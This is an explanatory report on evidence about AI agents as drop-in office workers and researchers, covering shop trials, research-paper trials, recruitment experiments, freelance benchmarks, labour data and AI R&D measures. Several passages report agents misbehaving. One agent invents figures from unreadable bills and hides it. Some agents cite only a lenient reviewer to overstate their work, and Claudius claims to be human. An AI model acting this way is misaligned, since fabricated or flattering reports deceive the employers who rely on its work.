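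Anthropic could judge the shop's performance from its balance, without graders. Claudius, the AI running the shop, lost money. Employees talked it into selling items at a substantial loss, including cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also briefly claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

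Anthropic's *Project Vend* update (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. By then the shop was making a profit, which The Decoder puts down to the improved software and more bureaucracy. Claudius had tended to promise a low price and quick delivery as soon as someone asked for a product, so Anthropic made it look up the cost and delivery time first.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose job was to keep the business profitable. The manager helped less than the checks did. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents had much the same tendency to please, so neither could correct it in the other.

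In the second phase, customers could still manipulate the agents running the shop, and the agents made legal mistakes. When an employee suggested fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, the agents favoured the deal until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A human shopkeeper probably wouldn't know about that law either, but would be less likely to agree to the deal.

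The profit is hard to credit to any one change, because Anthropic introduced new models, tools and rules together. There was also no human shopkeeper for comparison. The customers were unusual because they worked for the company that made the AI, and some of them enjoyed tricking it. But a business that deals with the public will also meet a few people who try to trick it, and standard benchmarks don't include them. The models tested are now about a year old or more, so current ones might well need fewer rules.

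The second phase gives mixed support to the idea of a drop-in worker. New employees also get procedures and a manager, so it was fair to give them to Claudius. But Anthropic had to learn which checks Claudius needed by watching it lose money, and then build the tools for them. A small shop would expect to do much less of that for a person it hired.

### Six days on a research question

Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents much harder work, as R&D World reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They took the central questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days to answer one question and write its own paper, with $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus computing credits and open web access. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8. The people who wrote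 the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Without help, the agents had read the literature, set up the computers, run hundreds of experiments and formatted the papers, but they had trouble deciding which ideas deserved more time and when to give up on one that wasn't working. One reviewer found the experiments bizarre and the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

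More time or money might not have helped. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. The agents had tools to review their drafts and had detected many of the faults, but often didn't fix them. Over ten rounds on one paper, the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool and quoted its favourable verdict in their final reports.

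An office worker would have a similar problem if they ignored a manager's comments and quoted the one colleague who liked the draft. Little else in the trial applies to routine work, because nobody could tell the agents beforehand what a good answer would look like. The trial also covers only two papers, and the reviewers may have been hard to persuade that another approach was sensible because they had spent months on the same questions.

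### Few tasks and one employer

Trials like these are good for finding faults that an outside grader might miss. Someone from another organisation could have checked the data in Fable 5.1's chart, but would have had more trouble seeing that the chart didn't fit with everything else Epoch AI publishes. The people who run these trials also have a practical reason to judge the work honestly, because if they accept poor work, they have to publish it, sell it or fix it.

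The main weakness is the small number of tasks. Suppose 11 tasks are a random sample of an organisation's work, and a model can do one in ten such tasks to the required standard. It will fail all 11 about 31% of the time. Even a model that could do a quarter of the work would fail all of them about 4% of the time. So failing every task shows that a model can't do most of the organisation's work, but it may still be able to do a useful part. Epoch AI's tasks weren't a random sample anyway, because Epoch AI had dropped one that AI could do.

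The judges may also be biased. People who test an AI on their own job normally know which work came from the AI, whereas the experts who graded *GDPval*, where models reached parity with professionals months ago, saw unlabelled files. A researcher may mark down an article because it isn't the one they would have written, or overlook mistakes because they are impressed that a machine wrote it at all. Comparing the AI's first attempt with the employer's usual standard can be unfair too. Ho gets comments from colleagues on his articles before he publishes them, but the models got none in Epoch AI's October test.

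The result also depends on who sets up the trial. Ho used AI as he normally did, and acknowledged that some programmers were much better at getting good work out of it. A company whose specialist spent a month preparing instructions and tools might get higher scores from the same model. Those scores would be worth knowing, but they would reflect more onboarding than most new employees get.

Epoch AI is also an unusual employer, because its staff design experiments, interpret data and explain the results to the public. Much of that is harder than processing invoices, so an AI that fails at it might still do well in an accounts office. But it might also do worse there, because small errors matter more in accounts work, and the work depends more on getting answers from other people.

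Ho suggested that people in other occupations try the same thing with three tasks they do regularly. For the month-end close, a finance manager could take a month that the clerk has already finished, give an agent the same files and compare the two sets of accounts. The mailbox would be the difficult part, because by the end of the month it contains the replies that the clerk had to ask for. Somebody would have to remove those replies and send each one only if the agent asked the right question.

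## Evidence from firms and the labour market

The trials at Epoch AI and Anthropic covered a few tasks or a single small shop. Other companies have used AI on thousands of real cases, sometimes in experiments that randomly assign people to deal with either the AI or a person. These experiments are the best evidence of how AI changes work, but each covers only one task. Usage records and employment statistics cover far more work but are much weaker evidence about causes.

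### Job interviews handed to an AI

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI that interviews job applicants by phone. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the AI and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose.

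The AI conducted the whole interview using the recruiters' own guide, which has up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer, with no assessment from the AI.

Among applicants assigned to a recruiter, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, a 12% increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Most of the increase in starts came from the extra offers, since people in the AI group who accepted an offer were only 6% more likely to start. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed the firm's recruiters, 36% predicted fewer offers after AI interviews and 15% predicted more.

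The AI covered slightly more topics than the recruiters, and its interviews drew out more answers that usually lead to an offer. But the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They gave those applicants higher scores, mainly by rating fewer low and more medium, so they may simply have been more lenient with people they hadn't interviewed themselves. If they had lowered their standards much, though, more of the new staff should have performed badly. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

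About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Even so, 78% of applicants who were given a choice picked the AI, perhaps because it was available at any hour.

Having the AI conduct the interviews didn't make hiring faster. Among people hired through phone interviews, the AI made contact after a median of 0.32 days, compared with 0.51 for recruiters. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after one of their own. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

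The savings were also small, because recruiters' wages in the Philippines are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. A firm paying the lowest price would recover a set-up cost of $10,000 after 8,475 interviews, but a firm paying the highest would never recover it. In a high-wage country, where a human interview might cost $6.37, a firm paying the lowest price would recover the set-up cost after 1,972 interviews. These are rough calculations rather than figures from the firm's accounts, and they leave out any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they didn't conduct.

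Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two more experiments, on a recruitment platform. One randomised whether recruiters saw a report of an AI interview when they drew up a shortlist. The other made the AI interview a compulsory stage of a real hiring process. Human interviewers, who didn't know how each candidate had reached the shortlist, then passed a larger share of the candidates chosen with the help of AI interviews, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The margins of error are wide, and the larger difference could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the candidates invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. Aka and Palikot think this mostly screened out people who weren't keen on the job, but it also puts more of the burden of screening on applicants.

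A first interview for a call-centre job is easy to hand over to AI because it is short, it follows a guide, and the firm conducts thousands of them. The recruiters kept the rest of their job, including the hiring decisions. Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment covers only one AI provider, one labour market and one type of job.

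### Small jobs from Upwork

Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, has run its own study, *UpBench*. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose 322 simple, clearly defined jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Nine in ten had a budget between $10 and $200, according to Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index*. Upwork (2025) says such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

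Experienced freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 requirements for each job. An agent was counted as completing a job only if its work met every requirement marked critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer could comment on each requirement and the agent would try again.

| Type of job | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Claude Sonnet 4 after comments | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 after comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
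| All 322 jobs | 39.8% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 33.5% |
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% | 84% | 53% | 63% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% | 21% | 31% |
| Admin support | 21% | 27% | 6% | 18% |

Admin support, which is mostly data entry and transcription, had the lowest average completion rate. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* concludes that a job can be simple to describe and still be hard for an agent to finish. The agents' limited tools may be a better explanation. They could read text attachments, but the most common attachments were images and PDF files. They also had no web access, so they couldn't do jobs like one of Upwork's samples, which is to copy a list of banks from a website.

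Some rubrics are also odd. In another sample job, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to supply the topic later, but the rubric requires a particular title about obesity. The freelancer who wrote that rubric seems to have described one finished post instead of the client's request. All three models in the study are more than a year old, so its scores are weak evidence of what a well-equipped agent could do with the same jobs now.

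A round of comments rescued between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs that went back to an agent. Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry without comments, so part of the gain may come from having a second chance. They also give a formula for the job value at which expert help starts to pay:

V = (extra cost of the help) ÷ (increase in the success rate).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the comments raised the success rate by 11.4 percentage points. If they cost an average of $5 per job, they pay off only for jobs worth more than about $44. Many jobs in the study were worth less.

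These agents usually failed at simple jobs even after detailed comments on each requirement. New employees get comments on their work too, so an agent that needs a round of corrections could still be a drop-in worker. But an employer would expect someone hired for data entry to get a simple job right after feedback that detailed.

### People and agents doing the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents work. They hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page, and recorded their screens, mouse clicks and typing. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

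On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Agents and people went through similar steps in the same order, but the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including design work. People used spreadsheets and drawing programs, where they could see mistakes as they worked. They also went back to the instructions more often, particularly on long tasks.

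Some agents hid their failures. One that had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and didn't mention it. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. That might do no harm with public reports, but a company's own invoices can't be replaced with documents from the web.

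The agent that invented the figures succeeded after the researchers showed it how a person had opened the bills one at a time, noted the figures and then combined them. This is encouraging for a drop-in worker, since many offices have written procedures they could give it. The same kind of help didn't work on a data analysis task, where the agent already knew the steps but couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the two together were 68.7% faster than the person alone.

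The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of their recordings. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people who didn't use it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower because they had to check and fix the result. This slowdown is weak evidence against handing over whole tasks, because it comes from only about three recordings and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled people were more likely to hand everything over.

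### Accounts from back offices

Investors and suppliers have described agents doing routine office work on a large scale in 2026, though their accounts lack comparison groups. *Agent经济学拐点*, a Chinese news article by 赵 on the economics of agents, summarises interviews by Fabrizio Serafini, an AI investor at the venture capital firm a16z. One recruitment agency has fully automated the data entry that follows each candidate's interview, using a small, cheap model. An IT services company runs 27 agent workflows that handle between 1,500 and 2,100 support tickets a day. It hopes to move 20% to 25% of the staff on its low-margin contracts to other work.

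Serafini puts the cost of running an agent at $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for outsourced staff in India and $30 to $45 for back-office staff in the US. These figures don't account for how much work an agent or a person finishes in an hour.

The failures in his account are ordinary clerical ones. An agent misreads a contract that gives a customer 60 days to pay and enters 30. The record looks normal until the customer receives a wrong invoice. In another case, an agent submits an insurance claim and the website confirms receipt, but two days later an adjuster phones to check the policy number. No one tells the agent about the call, so the claim stalls. A more intelligent model wouldn't help unless the company had arranged to notify the agent of such calls.

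Serafini stands to gain if agents succeed, and companies are more likely to talk about projects that went well. Still, his examples show that some firms have handed narrow, repetitive processes over to agents completely. In each case, someone designed the process around the agent, which a drop-in worker wouldn't need.

### How much work people delegate

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where Claude does the task largely by itself, and augmentation, where the person works on it with Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had become slightly more common by February 2026. It made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, up from 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land. So people there were not handing over more of their tasks, even though the models had improved.

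Experience doesn't seem to make people delegate more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that long-standing users are 8.7 percentage points less likely than newcomers to give Claude an instruction without following up. They also bring it harder tasks, which may need more discussion.

Claude seems to do better on long tasks when users stay involved. In data from November 2025, when companies' own software sent the requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate on these requests fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In chats, where users can correct it along the way, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% at around 19 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude judged the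 success of each task from the transcript, which doesn't show whether an employer later used the work. Chat users may also give up on unpromising tasks early or not try them at all.

Experienced users of programming agents give them more freedom than new users do, but keep watching them. In a study from February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without their approval for each step in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users, but interrupted it more often. Only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work lasted longer than 45 minutes. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the current figures are probably higher.

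None of these records cover what happens to the work after the conversation ends. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) therefore added a survey that asks users how AI is changing their work. It also began publishing separate figures for Cowork, its agent for office tasks, which should eventually show more clearly how much office work people hand over entirely.

### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic is probably further ahead in using agents than almost any other employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Sales staff closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts per person. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools, but the tools may not have caused all of the rise, because people may adopt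 a tool when they take on work it suits.

Anthropic is now limited by how much attention people can give to what the agents produce. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

Programming is the occupation where AI has taken over most of the central task. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures are hard to interpret together, because if people wrote the remaining tenth by hand, each engineer would be typing about four and a half times as much code as in 2024 while also directing several agents. Either Claude's share is well above 90%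 or the company counted code differently for the two figures.

Forty-five times as much code also doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software, because an agent can produce a thousand lines where a careful engineer would have written fifty, and someone has to maintain all of them.

Writing code has always been only part of an engineer's job. If customers complain that an invoicing program charges some of them twice, an engineer has to find out which customers are affected, decide whether the fault lies in the program or in how a bank reports payments, and agree on refunds with the finance team. The fix may be three lines long, but the engineer then has to release it without disrupting other customers and respond if it goes wrong. Claude could write all of the code in this example and, increasingly, do some of the investigating, but an engineer would still be responsible for the result.

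AI is affecting who gets hired at Anthropic, even though it hasn't replaced the company's engineers. When hiring, managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to write code. Junior positions also make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before.

### Missing jobs

Office employment in the US is falling, as would be expected if drop-in workers were already common. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

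About 800,000 of the missing jobs are growth that the old trend predicted but that didn't happen, so this part of the figure depends on whether the trend would otherwise have continued. The timing also points to other causes, at least at first. Few companies could have been replacing office staff with AI when the decline began in April 2023, because GPT-4 was only a month old and agents still failed at most simple desktop tasks a year later.

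Firms also had other reasons to stop hiring. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by May 2023, which made it expensive to borrow for expansion. Many technology companies had also hired far more people than they needed during the pandemic. An overstaffed company can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which would produce the same pattern of reduced hiring as AI.

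In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published a study based on data from ADP, a large US payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in a similar way. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at some companies can't explain the result.

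But interest rates and over-hiring could have affected young programmers more than young nurses at the same employer. "Exposed" means only that AI could help with many of an occupation's tasks, and the payroll data don't record whether the employer used AI.

Other studies find little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had not changed average pay or hours by more than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before capable office agents existed. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a more recent US study based on evidence from company executives, found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment. Large companies expected AI to cut their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest gains.

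Baslandze and colleagues also found that routine clerical roles were declining while relative demand for skilled technical staff was rising. This fits with the small overall effect, because a company can cut clerks and hire engineers without changing its headcount. AI taking over routine office work would also produce this shift, but clerical jobs were disappearing long before language models arrived.

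### Why job losses don't reveal a drop-in worker

Even if AI caused all the missing jobs, that wouldn't show that it can do a clerk's job. If a company gives its ten accounts clerks an AI assistant that makes each one 25% faster, eight clerks can do the work of ten. If the company then doesn't replace the next two who leave, two jobs disappear although no AI has done a whole job. The payroll would be the same if the company had kept eight clerks and given the other two posts to drop-in workers.

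Employment statistics can also miss AI's effect on jobs. A growing company could fill its next ten vacancies with AI and keep all its staff, and the statistics would show no losses. A company might also freeze hiring because its directors expect AI to do the work next year, so the jobs would disappear before the drop-in worker exists.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. A company with 200 similar branches could randomly choose half of them to fill their next vacant accounts post with an AI, while the others hire a person. It would have to count everyone's hours for a year, including the time colleagues spend answering the AI's questions and correcting its work. An auditor who doesn't know which branches used AI would also have to check both sets of accounts.

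## Routine work and novel research

People often assume that AI will take over routine work before original research. Human careers seem to support this. Most school-leavers could learn to do a company's accounts, but few people ever prove a new theorem, and those who do have usually studied for many years.

OpenAI used the same order in its five levels of AI, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. The levels, in order, are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that can act on a user's behalf, innovators that can help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. A drop-in knowledge worker would be a very good agent, so on this scale it should arrive before an innovator.

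Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, chose the automation of science as his milestone in a series of blog posts in 2021. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and meant AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He didn't say that AI had to automate office work first, although automating science sounds much harder, and he thought PASTA might be narrower than a general human-level AI.

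Aschenbrenner expected one system to do both routine office work and novel research. He described an AI researcher's job as "fairly straightforward": read the literature, think of new questions, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat. On this view, a system that could work alone on a large project for weeks could do this job and most others that people do at a computer.

By late 2026, neither view fitted the evidence well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model passed only 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, the simulated company where agents work through program interfaces.

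### Three kinds of research

Research includes several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than at others. Suppose a developer wants to build a better language model. Somebody has to decide whether to work on the training data, the learning method or something else. If they choose the data, they then have to decide which mixtures to try and what the results mean. This work may also raise a precisely stated question, such as whether a formula holds for every possible mixture, and then somebody only has to answer it.

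Researchers call good judgement in such decisions "taste". *TastyBench*, a proposed test of taste in language models, separates strategic taste, which is needed to choose a problem, from tactical taste, which is needed to design experiments and interpret them. Solving a stated problem needs less strategic taste because someone has already chosen the problem.

### Solving a stated problem

AI has made the most progress here. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. A day later there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

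OpenAI and Anthropic also each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 4 on, or switch 9 off, or switch 12 on", and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules.

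With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so a program that tries them all may need twice as long for each switch added. Better methods had reduced the growth to about 1.3ⁿ, so each extra switch still multiplied the work by about 1.3. According to the hypothesis, any method would have worst cases in which each added switch kept multiplying the work by some fixed number greater than 1.

The AI models found methods whose work grows more slowly than that. Anthropic called its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where o(n) is an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The square root of n is one example, though not necessarily the exponent in these proofs. With 10,000 switches, 2 to the power of √n has 31 digits, while 2ⁿ has 3,011. Such a method can still be far too slow to use, and the refutation leaves the more famous question of P versus NP open.

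An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results showing that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support.

GPT-6 Astra has also helped to improve a result about how close together prime numbers can be. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. With Astra's help, the figure is now 186.

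All of these are original research by any ordinary standard, and some of the best people in each field had tried the same problems. But people had already written the problems down, in some cases decades earlier, and agreed they were worth solving.

### Choosing and running experiments

An AI needs both judgement and programming skill to do scientific experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the judgement alone. The model under test, called the Researcher, can't write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment in words, and another agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Two more AI models check the messages between the Researcher and the Coder to keep each to its own part of the work.

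The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. A Researcher can use one powerful AI chip for up to 40 hours of computing within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and had the same limits, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

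The main score is the compute multiplier, which measures how much less computing a model needs than the expert to get equally good results. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that takes the expert's run 40 hours. The error range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run with an expert cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's pay.

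The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they looked only at the quality of the final result, a measure that has doubled about every 15 months throughout. So models have rapidly become more efficient at reaching results that an expert can reach, but have improved much more slowly at going beyond them. The scoring method may add to this difference, because it counts the weaker side's whole 40 hours even if that side found its best solution after 25 and then got stuck.

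An AI classifier looked at 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. In the more successful runs, most submissions combined published methods in a new way. The experts' submissions had no new major component either, so this may not be a limit specific to AI. Of the experts' submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed a published component. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little to come up with a new idea, or the task may not require one.

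The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it had less chance of noticing when an improvement was due to luck.

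Every task in *TasteVal* also comes with a quick, reliable score, which most research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. The result still suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on knowing exactly what they are trying to improve.

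Researchers with very good intuition for a field can avoid running some experiments by predicting the results. *SciPredict* found that AI models correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental results, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models' confidence ratings were also a poor guide to which predictions to trust, since even predictions rated very confident were right only about 20% of the time.

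Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing the next step Claude would have taken with the human researcher's at difficult points in Anthropic's own research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures may overstate Claude's judgement, because difficult points are where a person is most likely to have chosen badly.

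### Choosing the problem

There is very little evidence on whether AI can choose good problems. The closest thing to a direct test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. Baig and colleagues then asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where one had a clearly higher rating.

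Guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Ratings by other researchers agreed with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent work, scored close to 50%.

The human ratings aren't very reliable either. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by adding the discussions, keeping only ratings that people felt strongly about, and dropping pairs with similar scores. The ratings also measure only what researchers preferred, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

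Some of the pairs also compare two ways of answering the same question, which is closer to planning a project than to choosing one. On 74 pairs where the proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. So the gap may be smaller for choosing a problem, but 74 pairs are too few to conclude much.

The other evidence is indirect. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and Epoch AI found that models reused existing ideas in its research tasks. A proper test would be so slow that the model would be badly out of date by the end. A laboratory could let a model choose half of its projects for two years and then ask outsiders to judge all the results without knowing which projects the model had chosen.

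### How much research Claude leads

Measuring how much of a research job AI does requires a list of the job's tasks. The US government's occupational database lists tasks for computer scientists that are too vague to be much help, such as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does everything with little or no human involvement.

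Many of the tasks are routine in the everyday sense, such as watching training runs for problems and keeping large groups of computers working. Epoch AI based the ratings on its own judgement and calls them quite subjective. It split up any task whose parts AI might take over at very different times, and was especially careful with tasks that need taste, because people disagree about those.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index that uses this scale to rate how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, which is level 4 on the scale, means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it where necessary and approves the result.

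According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 (AI does large parts under close direction) or higher, and none was rated level 5.

A task counts as "led" by Claude even if a person decided that it needed doing. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Claude traces the fault, writes a fix and tests it, and the engineer reads the explanation and approves the change. Claude led that task, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research.

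The rapid rise is also hard to interpret because a task counts only once it reaches level 4. If Claude was just below that level on many tasks in February, a moderate improvement could have brought all of them up to it by August. Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The risk is real, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

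METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews with staff, also depicts AI as a very productive assistant. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

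Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions.

### Why a proof can be easier than an office chore

Learning to process invoices is much easier for a person than settling a famous conjecture. An AI has different strengths, and several features of mathematics suit it.

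A mathematical conjecture is fully stated from the start. The rules of 3-SAT fit in a paragraph, and a model has already been trained on much of the published mathematics that might help. An accounts clerk, by contrast, has to know things that nobody has written down. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

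A computer can also check a finished proof. In Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the program rejects a proof with a gap in it, however convincing it sounds. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof. But no program can confirm that freight costs rose because of a fuel surcharge, so somebody has to look at the invoices and perhaps phone the haulier.

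Automatic checking makes it possible to try many times and keep only what works. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Now suppose an AI makes supplier payments and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 500 payments in a month are right is

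0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Over enough attempts, an AI mathematician that fails 99 times in 100 will almost certainly solve its problem, while an AI clerk with a 99% success rate will almost certainly make a mistake. In practice, attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. But the difference remains as long as research requires only one success and office work must have very few failures.

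A failed attempt at a proof also does little harm, since it only uses computing power and can be deleted, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. AI companies can try a hundred open problems and announce only the three they solve, but a clerk can't choose which of this month's invoices to process. The famous proofs show what AI can do at its best, and an employer has to care at least as much about what it does on an ordinary day.

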